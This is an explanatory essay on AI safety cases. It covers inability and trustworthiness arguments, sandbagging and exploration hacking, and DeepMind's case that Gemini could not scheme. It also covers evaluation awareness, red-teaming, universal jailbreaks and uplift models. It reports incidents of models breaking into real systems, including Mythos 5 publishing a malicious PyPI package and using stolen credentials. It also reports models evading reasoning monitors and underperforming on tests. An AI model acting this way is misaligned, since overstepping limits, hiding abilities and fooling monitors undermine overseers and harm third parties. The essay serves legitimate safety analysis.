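In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause a catastrophe even though it could. To support this, the developer shows that the model behaves as intended in a wide variety of tests and will continue to do so in use. Showing that it will continue is difficult because the conditions change. Members of the public may together spend far more effort on tricking a model than the testers did, and one of them may find a rare input that triggers dangerous behaviour. A model might also behave well only while it waits for a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues expected that ruling this out would require fundamental research advances.

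In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers' judgement that the system is safe. The developer has to show that the advisers judge safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers, and that they do so consistently. This first requires a trustworthiness argument about the advisers, so deference only moves the problem to a different model. Deference could still help if the advisers were simpler or better understood than the system.

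Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on the families in roughly this order as models became more powerful. They also rated sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems, and no argument received full marks on all three.

A safety case can combine families of argument, since a model may be unable to help with a biological weapon but able to write malicious software. The developer should say which family it is relying on for each harm. Otherwise a reader may take a record of good behaviour as proof that the model lacks the ability to cause that harm, or the reverse.

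### Two general structures

The families classify arguments by the reason they give for safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies every part of the case. Claims can be assertion-based, constraint-based or capability-based, and arguments can be demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based or normative. The paper lists seven types of evidence: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, operational data and model-based.

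In these terms, the claim that a system cannot help a novice hacker is capability-based. The test scores are empirical evidence, and a specialist's estimate of how an apprentice would score is expert-driven. Lee and colleagues expect the categories to overlap in real cases. They propose them partly because companies use words differently, so one team's "robustness claim" may mean something else to another. A common vocabulary would help a regulator compare two companies' cases, but she would still have to judge whether each argument works, because good and bad risk-based arguments get the same label. Lee and colleagues also provide templates for arranging the parts, and apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

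The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of Habli and colleagues links four arguments in a structure drawn in GSN. Two are the arguments about the general-purpose model and the wider system, which in the pharmacy example had to be consistent about whether a pharmacist checks every note. The third covers models trained for one purpose and has to justify the data used to train and test them. The fourth is an ethical argument, which weighs safety against principles such as privacy and fairness and explains why the people affected should accept the result.

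Habli and colleagues illustrate the links with a system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One clinical hazard is that the system recommends a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The developer's technical response is to penalise the model for such recommendations during training. A reviewer should be able to trace the connection between the hazard and the training penalty in both directions.

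The cyber template would fit into the BIG argument as one branch of the part about general-purpose models. A complete safety case is more likely to combine arguments in this way than to be a single chain from claim to test, particularly when different organisations write different parts. But each connection between parts also needs a warrant, and when two organisations wrote those parts, it may be that neither feels responsible for providing it.

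Some trade-offs in the ethical part are unavoidable, as Habli and colleagues say, but a developer that has not yet set its acceptance criterion could use them to excuse any hazard that was expensive to reduce. To prevent this, the developer would have to decide how much risk is tolerable before weighing safety against everything else.

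## Evidence that a model cannot or will not cause the harm

Inability and trustworthiness arguments both rely mainly on tests of the model itself. Most developers started with inability arguments because a developer who can still show that a model is unable to cause the harm doesn't need to know how it would choose to behave.

### From a failed test to "cannot"

Proxy tasks are exercises that stand in for the real harm, such as the capture-the-flag challenges in the cyber template. In an inability argument, the developer hopes the model will fail them. This rewards carelessness, because a tester who writes muddled instructions or forgets to supply a tool gets the result the developer wants.

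Elicitation is the effort to bring out everything the model can do. Testers improve the instructions, supply software tools, allow many attempts and train the model on similar tasks. They also need a version that does not refuse, because a model that declines to write malicious code may still be able to write it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes using a variant with reduced safety training to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign.

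Even good testers miss some of what a model can do, so developers leave a safety margin. Suppose apprentice hackers solve 50 of 100 exercises and a developer treats that score as dangerous. It might set its own alarm at 30. If a model solves 20, the 30-point gap between its score and the apprentices' has to cover any ability the testers missed, plus whatever users gain from better tools before the next round of tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind uses its "alert thresholds" in this way. If a model stays below them, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular tests will also be below the dangerous level. Because a margin relies on a forecast, developers should base its size on how fast scores have risen in the past.

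A safety margin on test scores does not protect against sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. A model that hides an ability can score far below any threshold, so its failures don't show that it lacks the ability. Training the model on the task should help, since training rewards success. But a model could avoid trying the strategies that training would reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and they do not yet have a robust way to rule it out.

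### What 300 clean trials allow

Suppose a developer runs n trials and the model does nothing dangerous in any of them. If the chance of a dangerous result in each trial is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of a completely clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants the largest p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

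p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a developer who sees no dangerous results in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. But a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 dangerous results in a million uses. Barrett and colleagues write that engineers of systems that could do severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of about one in a billion. Under the same rule, that would take three billion clean trials, and they know of no method that has reached such a figure by testing a system only from the outside.

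The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are ten tasks, each worded thirty ways, they are not independent. The developer may then have little more than ten trials' worth of evidence, and ten clean trials are consistent with a rate of up to 26%.

The other assumption is that the trials resemble actual use. Suppose a fault appears only after an agent has kept notes for several weeks, and then in one session out of twenty. Three hundred tests of a fresh agent would all come out clean and suggest an upper bound of about 1%, while the true rate for long-running agents would be 5%. Another 3,000 tests of the same kind would lower the bound to about 0.1%, even further from the true rate. Attackers cause a similar problem because they try different phrasings until one works, so a failure rate measured on random requests does not apply to them.

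### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The case covers the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. Its main claim is that the model could not cause severe harm there even if its aims conflicted with the developer's.

The argument has two steps. First, a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth, the ability to act without overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, meaning that the model knows what it is and where it is running, and can use that knowledge. Second, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. With H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness:

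- H requires S and A.
- The model lacks S or lacks A.
- Therefore the model cannot cause H.

Lacking either ability is enough to stop the model from causing the harm, so the conclusion that it cannot is wrong only if both sets of tests are wrong. If each set had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors were unrelated, the chance of both being wrong would be 1%. But the errors may well be related, because poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance would make the model look harmless on both sets.

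Phuong and colleagues argue that a model would need stealth by comparing it with employees. Ordinary oversight has kept all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need the skill of those few. They also list reasons to doubt this. A model works faster than a person, may have more opportunities to do harm, and may be supervised less because supervision costs money. It might also write code that no reviewer can follow. Each of these lowers the amount of stealth a model would need, so the first step of the argument could fail even if every test result is right.

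There were five stealth tests. In one, the model had to spot an opportunity for subversion, then alter or delete the traces without being detected. In another, it had to word prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both, and these are the most informative results in the safety case. A third test involved breaking rules as part of a long-term strategy, which a model could fail simply because it plans badly. A fourth concerned patterns of oversight. In the fifth, models tried to sway a person's decision and succeeded without detection 35–56% of the time. That success rate is hard to reconcile with a claim of harmlessness, although it may reflect persuasiveness more than stealth.

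The eleven tests of situational awareness mostly had the model act as an agent on a Linux computer. In nine of them, it could finish the task only by realising that it had to change a configuration file. In the other two, it had to repair a broken tool or find information in logs. The model did not reliably complete these tasks. Barrett and colleagues count about three distinct tests among the eleven, and even if the model failed three independent trials, its true success rate could be as high as 63%. A model might also fail because it gives up easily or handles tools badly, even if it is aware of its situation.

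The awareness tests have another weakness, which more tests would not fix. A model with enough situational awareness could recognise such a test and would have a reason to fail it, so the results are least reliable for the models that are most important to exclude. Barrett and colleagues concluded that both sets of tests gave moderate support to claims about the tests themselves and weak support to claims about real use, which seems fair for the 2025 model.

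### The inability claims left in late 2026

The same case would be much harder to make for the models of late 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November findings on its newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing tests than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The first finding counts against a claim that the model lacks situational awareness, and the second against a claim that it lacks stealth, though neither shows stealth at the level of the best humans.

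OpenAI has dropped the inability argument for cybersecurity, classing GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol as "Critical", the top level in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports the strongest cyber abilities of any model Anthropic had released at the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still made a narrower claim, that it saw "no indication" the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. Seeing no indication of a capability is weaker than having evidence that the model lacks it, particularly for attacks that nobody has thought of.

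In biology, Anthropic still claims inability, but only for developing new weapons. It accepts that its leading models have what it calls CB-1 capabilities, meaning they could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It denies that they have reached CB-2, where a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called its conclusion about CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

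Anthropic had expert teams use Mythos 5.2, released in November, to work on hard scientific scenarios. Graders gave none of the teams' reports more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but they estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* accepts the conclusion and asks what score would have changed it. This is a good question because, if a developer has not fixed the dangerous score in advance, each new model can do slightly better than the last and still pass.

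The claim about AI research is weaker still. Anthropic's test is whether AI has doubled the pace of AI development for a sustained period, and Anthropic says its measurements do not show this. thezvi objects that METR had just estimated a speed-up inside the company of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. METR's figure was for a different internal model, close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. The upper end of the range matters most for an inability claim, and a range that reaches 3 cannot show that the true figure is below 2. OpenAI instead classed GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level.

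### Tests of behaviour and the incidents they missed

If a developer concedes that a model could cause a harm, the safety case must rest on safeguards around the model or on evidence that the model would not cause it. Much of the evidence about behaviour comes from simulations in which testers place the model in an invented company, give it tools and a goal, and watch for misbehaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found frontier models covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later.

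Tests of a model's behavior are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. One clear case of covert code changes shows that a model will make them in some conditions, but even after a hundred runs without any, it might still make them in conditions that weren't tested.

In four incidents, Anthropic's models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises and mistakenly left them with internet access, although the models were told in their instructions that they had none. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

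Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. They involved six runs, or one in 23,500, so a random sample of 300 transcripts would have had about a 1.3% chance of including even one. But when Anthropic rebuilt the critical situation as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The behavior was very rare overall but common in one kind of situation, and Anthropic had not previously tested a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

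The incidents also showed that a model's own account of itself is weak evidence. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. In July, Anthropic took this largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later tested the explanation by rerunning the model from points in the transcript with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards finishing the task, and regretted making such strong claims about what the model believed.

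This kind of experiment is stronger evidence than the model's reasoning alone, because it shows what the behaviour depends on. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, but it was much less likely to do so when given added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Both models acted recklessly, but a developer could reasonably rely on clear instructions to restrain one of them more than the other.

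The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took such actions in roughly 30% of the rebuilt tests. In every case they first stated, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic was therefore cautious about using the figure to predict how the models would behave on real systems.

### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It weakens the evidence from an evaluation only if the model behaves differently as a result. In that case, the developer may learn little about how the model behaves when it doesn't recognize a test.

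A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so, so Anthropic also looks for this suspicion with interpretability tools, which analyse patterns of activity inside the model. An investigator examines each test transcript with these tools, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have influenced a concrete choice. In November 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reported that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

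As a rough illustration, suppose a developer has 300 clean trials and sets aside 43% of them. With only 171 trials left, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.8%. This loss would be modest if the model recognised tests at random. But the trials it fails to recognise are probably the mundane ones, and a test of whether it would sabotage its developer if given the chance is likely to look like a test.

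cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, in size or even direction. Both directions are possible. A model might be on its best behaviour because it suspects an audit, or it might attack a target because it takes the whole thing for a game, as Mythos 5 said it did. Without knowing which is more common, a reader can't tell whether a clean audit makes the model look safer than it is or a bad one makes it look worse. Anthropic's method of editing transcripts could help here, since it compares the same model in the same task with more and less evidence that the situation is real.

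Interpretability might eventually give more direct evidence, because it could distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that is hiding it. Its results so far are tentative. In the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that interpretability tools "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state. This evidence justifies further investigation, but a safety case could hardly rely on it.

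### An argument from how the model learned

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by researchers from AISI, tries to rely less on behavioural tests by arguing mainly from how the model learns. Its hypothetical system is an AI research agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a question, let it work for perhaps twelve hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre. The harm to prevent is sabotage, such as false results in safety research.

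In the debates that train the agent, rewards depend on the judge's verdict. Training aims for an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could do noticeably better by changing its approach. If honesty is the best approach, the model should then give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. Continued training is supposed to keep the error rate below a limit, ε, while the model is in use.

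The argument needs several assumptions, including the absence of exploration hacking, in which the debaters avoid some winning strategies during training. If they do this, training may converge before it reaches the equilibrium. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and train the other further against it. If the frozen debater's rewards hardly fall, it was probably not avoiding winning strategies. The AISI researchers call the lack of a robust check a major gap.

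Another assumption is that a dishonest debater cannot win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side could find in a practical amount of time. The researchers propose a form of debate in which one side divides its case into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. This works only if small changes in those probabilities don't alter the final answer. They had no evidence that this condition holds and left that part of their diagram blank. But they note that the system gives no answer when the condition fails, which makes it less useful but no less safe.

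The human judgements used to set the rewards must also be sound. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but if the judges shared a bias, the model would learn to exploit it.

Finally, the setting must tolerate the remaining errors. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and ε is 0.1%, ten actions will be wrong on average. Since nobody knows which ten, the researchers treat them as if a highly competent adversary had chosen them. The case then holds only if ten well-chosen actions cannot do unacceptable damage. This is plausible in a sealed datacentre, but an agent with access to a company's live systems might do that much damage with one action. So the alignment argument depends on containment, which failed at OpenAI in July 2026.

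The researchers did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind. Their sketch is most useful as a list of what remains to be proved. Exploration hacking is also a problem well outside debate, because it undermines the training that testers use to expose hidden abilities.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a working safety case about misalignment. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated as "very low", though not fully negligible, the risk that a deployed model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The evidence was strongly reassuring about plans that a model would have to carry out reliably and undetected over a long time, but less so about other plans. Anthropic reached nearly the same rating for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, it rated the risk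 from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher" than for earlier models, having seen that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has the most developed argument. It treats the risk from each kind of misalignment as a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that nothing prevents

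Anthropic makes eight numbered claims to argue that these factors are small. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claims 2 to 4 are that known kinds of misalignment do little harm, that an unknown and severe kind affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that unknown kinds limited to particular situations have low expected harm. Claims 5 and 6 are that the company would probably prevent much of the harm that did arise. Claims 7 and 8 cover routes to disaster that Anthropic failed to consider and misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose.

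Four kinds of evidence support the claim that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers trained models to be misaligned, an examination of the actual training, and the alignment tests. These are more varied than the evidence in DeepMind's case, but most of them rely on Claim 1, because the absence of visible misbehaviour is reassuring only if a model could not hide it. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly in tests of reasoning without leaving a trace, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. The argument that the models can be trusted therefore depends on showing that they are unable to deceive, and inability is difficult to prove.

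The argument about prevention depends on a similar assumption. In thezvi's summary, a model would need to plan so much to succeed even once that the company would catch it at least once. If monitoring had only a 20% chance of catching each of twenty attempts, the chance of missing all twenty would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, provided the misses were unrelated. But Anthropic later found that some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor misled by such reasoning once would probably be misled by it again, so the chance of missing all twenty attempts could be much higher than 1%. Other new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

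thezvi also asks how Anthropic can be sure it would notice misbehaviour, when about 141,000 runs had possible internet access and nobody spotted the break-ins until a later search. This is a strong objection to the claims about monitoring. It is less damaging to Claim 1, because the models in those incidents never tried to conceal what they had done.

In August, Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain of its own assessment, although the eight claims would still have supported the old rating. The rating stayed at "low" for Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the risk report's method but still agreed that the risk was low.

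That agreement may rest partly on the model's record in public use rather than on the argument. METR (2026) also accepted the rating when it reviewed the report on Opus 4.6, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer who writes the case before release does not have that evidence.

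## Evidence that safeguards limit misuse

A developer that concedes its model could help someone do serious harm can still argue that its safeguards make that help slow or expensive to get. The safeguards might be training that makes the model refuse, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, or account bans. The developer claims that most would-be attackers will give up or run out of time, so the expected harm stays below a threshold even if the safeguards sometimes fail.

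*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, calls a safety case based on safeguards against misuse "red teamed", because its main evidence comes from people who attack the safeguards on the developer's behalf. The paper acknowledges that these attacks measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, and that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

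*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to make that connection. It describes a hypothetical developer that offers an AI assistant to the public through its own servers. The attackers are novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

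The case therefore also needs a claim that the assistant adds no serious risk in any other way, such as by helping experts. This inability claim is hard to make for recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, includes mid-tier states and cybercrime groups among the attackers its safeguards must stop.

### What the red team measures

The developer starts with a representative set of harmful requests. Specialists in the relevant harm write requests for every stage of an attack, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The people who build the safeguards must not see the set, or they may protect the model only against those requests. Some requests are too dangerous to show even to the red team, so the specialists may write milder substitutes. The developer then has to show that its safeguards treat the substitutes like the originals. If it trained the model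 to refuse the substitutes more firmly, the test would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

The red team tries to get the requests answered, in any wording and any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the same model would give without safeguards). For each red team member, the developer plots the requests fulfilled against the hours spent. The curve climbs slowly if every request needs a new trick, but stays flat for hours and then rises sharply if the member finds a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests.

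The curves are weak evidence if the red team isn't trying hard to break the safeguards. An employee who owns shares in the company has a reason not to find flaws, because a flaw could delay a release. Clymer and colleagues propose using contractors who own no shares and earn a bonus for breaking the safeguards. They also propose a bug bounty, an open competition that pays outsiders only if they succeed.

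A bounty attracts a wider range of attackers and can run for as long as the model is in use. But an unclaimed bounty doesn't prove that no bypass exists, since someone who found one may have kept it or sold it elsewhere. The hypothetical developer therefore also watches black markets and buys any jailbreak that a novice could afford. The price is also evidence, because if a working jailbreak sells for $5,000, the developer can't claim that a novice with $30,000 would need months to get past the safeguards.

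A red team that kept losing its accounts would have little time to test anything else, so in the main test the developer only tells members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second team measures the penalty by trying to get new accounts despite identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't use. Suppose a red-teamer fulfils 20 requests in 40 hours and would have been banned four times, and a new account takes 15 hours to get. The curve then shows 100 hours for those 20 requests.

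The developer also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours against newly discovered jailbreaks. In the test, it also retrains them after every third fulfilled request, because the paper assumes that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. That assumption may be reasonable for someone who has to do slow physical work between questions, but it is much less reasonable for hacking, where OpenAI expects a serious attack to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model.

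### Turning effort into expected harm

The uplift model converts the red team's hours into expected harm. For any situation, the yearly risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across all attempts. The uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no model:

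U = R(protected) − R(none)

Specialists estimate a, D, f and the chance of success without the model. Tests of the model's capabilities help them estimate the chance with an unprotected model. The red team's results enter in the last step:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

An attacker with an unprotected model makes Q requests per unit of time, so r requests take r/Q. Safeguards add E(r), the time needed to evade them for r requests. The equation means that safeguards delay the attacker's progress by E(r) but do not reduce it.

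The paper gives no values for a real model, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 novices a year attempt a cyberattack that would do $100 million of damage, and that the developer will accept $50 million a year of added expected harm. For every month's worth of requests, a user must spend two extra months evading the safeguards. Nine months with the protected model therefore gets them only as far as three months would without safeguards.

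| Attempts a year | Time spent on each | Chance of success, no model | Chance, unprotected model | Chance, protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 month | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 15 | 3 months | 0 | 4% | 1% |
| 5 | 9 months | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.1** | **2.4** | **0.35** |

The unprotected model would add 2.3 successful attacks a year, or $230 million of expected harm. The protected model would add 0.25, or $25 million, which is half the limit. The 80 attackers who give up after a month account for a third of the successes with the unprotected model and none with the protected one. The five most patient attackers account for more than half of the successes with the protected model.

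### One bypass that everyone can use

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that each attacker must do all the work of evading the safeguards. A published universal jailbreak violates this assumption because other attackers can copy it instead of developing their own. E(r) then falls almost to zero, and the protected model behaves like the unprotected one.

In the example, the bypass would raise the added harm from about $2 million a month to about $19 million. If the developer closed it after one month, the total for the year would be about $42 million, still within the limit. If the developer took two months, the total would be about $59 million. Two bypasses that each lasted a month would produce the same total, so the developer also needs to know how often new ones will appear.

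Clymer and colleagues propose that developers keep checking the safety case after release. The red team continues to attack the safeguards and searches the internet for jailbreaks that others have found. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, but they tested it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to complete their attempts at misuse.

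The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers, which seems optimistic for one that makes the news. It also assumes that attacks are slow. The paper accepts that one month is too long if a person with a universal jailbreak could cause large-scale harm within days, and leaves such threats as an open question. A developer worried about them would have to show that it could block the jailbreak before anyone used it, which is a much stronger claim than being able to fix it in time.

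### Attackers, attempts and other models

The red team must be at least as good as the attackers it stands in for. One claim in the safety case is that red-teamers are more competent on average than individual novices and have at least the same resources. This is believable for novices. The red-teamers may even have an advantage, since they learn the score of every answer they submit, while a real attacker may not know whether an answer is right until the attack fails.

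The best attacker matters more than the average one if the best attacker shares their method. A red team of a few dozen contractors can't match the variety of everyone who uses a popular model, and some outsiders will spend years trying to break its safeguards. Shah and colleagues propose compensating by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. This is sensible, but nobody knows how many hours of outside effort a given advantage makes up for.

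Test awareness is probably a smaller problem in tests of safeguards than in tests of a model's own behaviour. Clymer and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to have hidden aims that it could further by helping novices cause this kind of harm, so it has little reason to refuse the red team and then help a real attacker.

The estimates of attempts and successes are weaker. People planning an attack don't report it, so the number of attempts is largely a guess, and expected harm is proportional to that number. The model also holds the number fixed, although an assistant that makes attacks easier may lead more people to try. If releasing the assistant doubled the attempts in the example from 100 to 200, the added harm would rise from $25 million to $60 million with no change in the safeguards.

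To estimate the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds, the developer needs to know what people could do without the AI model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and rarely include this baseline. The uplift model does include one, but its paper relies on experts' judgement for the estimate.

Experiments can provide better evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared non-experts who used frontier models to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus with non-experts who had only the internet. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher for the group using frontier models. The 95% range was presumably 2.8 to 7.9, which is wide enough that the value chosen could determine whether a calculated risk exceeds a threshold. A feasible protocol is also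 only one step in an attack.

Attackers can also use several models. If another model with weaker safeguards can answer half of the requests in the example, the attacker has to evade the safeguards only for the other half, which adds one month rather than two to each month's worth of requests. Linear interpolation between the table's probabilities then gives an added harm of about $56 million, even if all 80 short attempts still fail.

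Clymer and colleagues address attackers' use of several models only by allowing red-teamers to use other AI models. That helps with the evasion curves but doesn't settle whose risk the developer is measuring. If two developers' models each supply a different half of the answers, each developer could truthfully report almost no uplift from its model alone. The tests should therefore measure what attackers can do with the models combined.

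Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the obvious choice for the weaker model in a pair, because their developers can't patch or monitor downloaded copies. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In October it reported that filtering the training data of open-weight biological models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

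A developer shouldn't assume that safeguards on its different models will fail independently. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, so a bypass that defeated them on one model might work on the other.

### What testers have measured

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and they extract forbidden information nearly as accurate as an unprotected model would give. However, some systems have become harder to jailbreak. The institute's December 2025 report compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

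The improvement is uneven. In December 2025, the head of the institute's red team reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) that safeguards took about five hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break. The institute also found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Resistance seems to depend mostly on how much work the developer puts into it, so a developer can't apply an older model's safety case to a new model just because the new one is more capable.

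Cyber safeguards may have improved since then. Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026). The figures come from different systems and tests, so they can't establish a trend.

OpenAI published the fullest recent account of this evidence in July 2026. The company used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6, then tested the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them, though the 0% applies only to that attack.

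Four private organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. The UK institute then found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. Some remained effective throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing attacks. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

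The testers had help that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitor's reasoning and instant feedback on what the filters had flagged. An outsider would probably need much longer than the few hours they took. OpenAI argues that an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for every step of a cyberattack will soon find the effort prohibitive. The result still weakens that argument, because a universal jailbreak removes most of the effort.

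OpenAI also reports that its monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases in tests on deliberately difficult examples. The model gave safe responses to 94.3% of severe biology requests, a slightly lower rate than GPT-5.5's. If the two layers failed independently, about 0.3% of dangerous biology requests would get past both (5.7% × 5.2%). OpenAI trains them separately to make shared failures less likely. But the two percentages come from different test sets, and a determined attacker would look for requests that defeat both layers, so the attacker's true success rate could be much higher.

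These results are measured in hours, far less than the delay the safety case requires. In the worked example, the safeguards had to add two months to every month's worth of requests. Seven hours spent finding a universal jailbreak would add less than 5% to a month of full-time work. Even if a novice took ten times as long, the delay would be about two weeks, and the attacker would face it only once.

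The argument holds only if attackers have to keep spending effort, for example because bans are hard to evade or because developers fix a jailbreak before it has been much use. Attackers are also automating the search. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which makes expert hours a poorer measure of the effort an attack takes. A developer relying on safeguards would need to show how quickly it finds and closes a new bypass, and how soon the next one appears.

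## What threat models, penetration tests and security cases establish

Filters and account bans don't stop a thief who has copied the model weights. A developer who relies on such safeguards therefore also has to show that attackers can't take the weights. That is a security claim, which security engineers support with methods such as threat models, penetration tests and security cases.

### A threat model for model weights

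In security, a threat model describes the assets worth protecting, the attackers who might want them and the paths those attackers could take. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, concentrates on a model's weights partly because they contain the result of all the expensive work. Google reportedly spent nearly $200 million on training Gemini Ultra, but a thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

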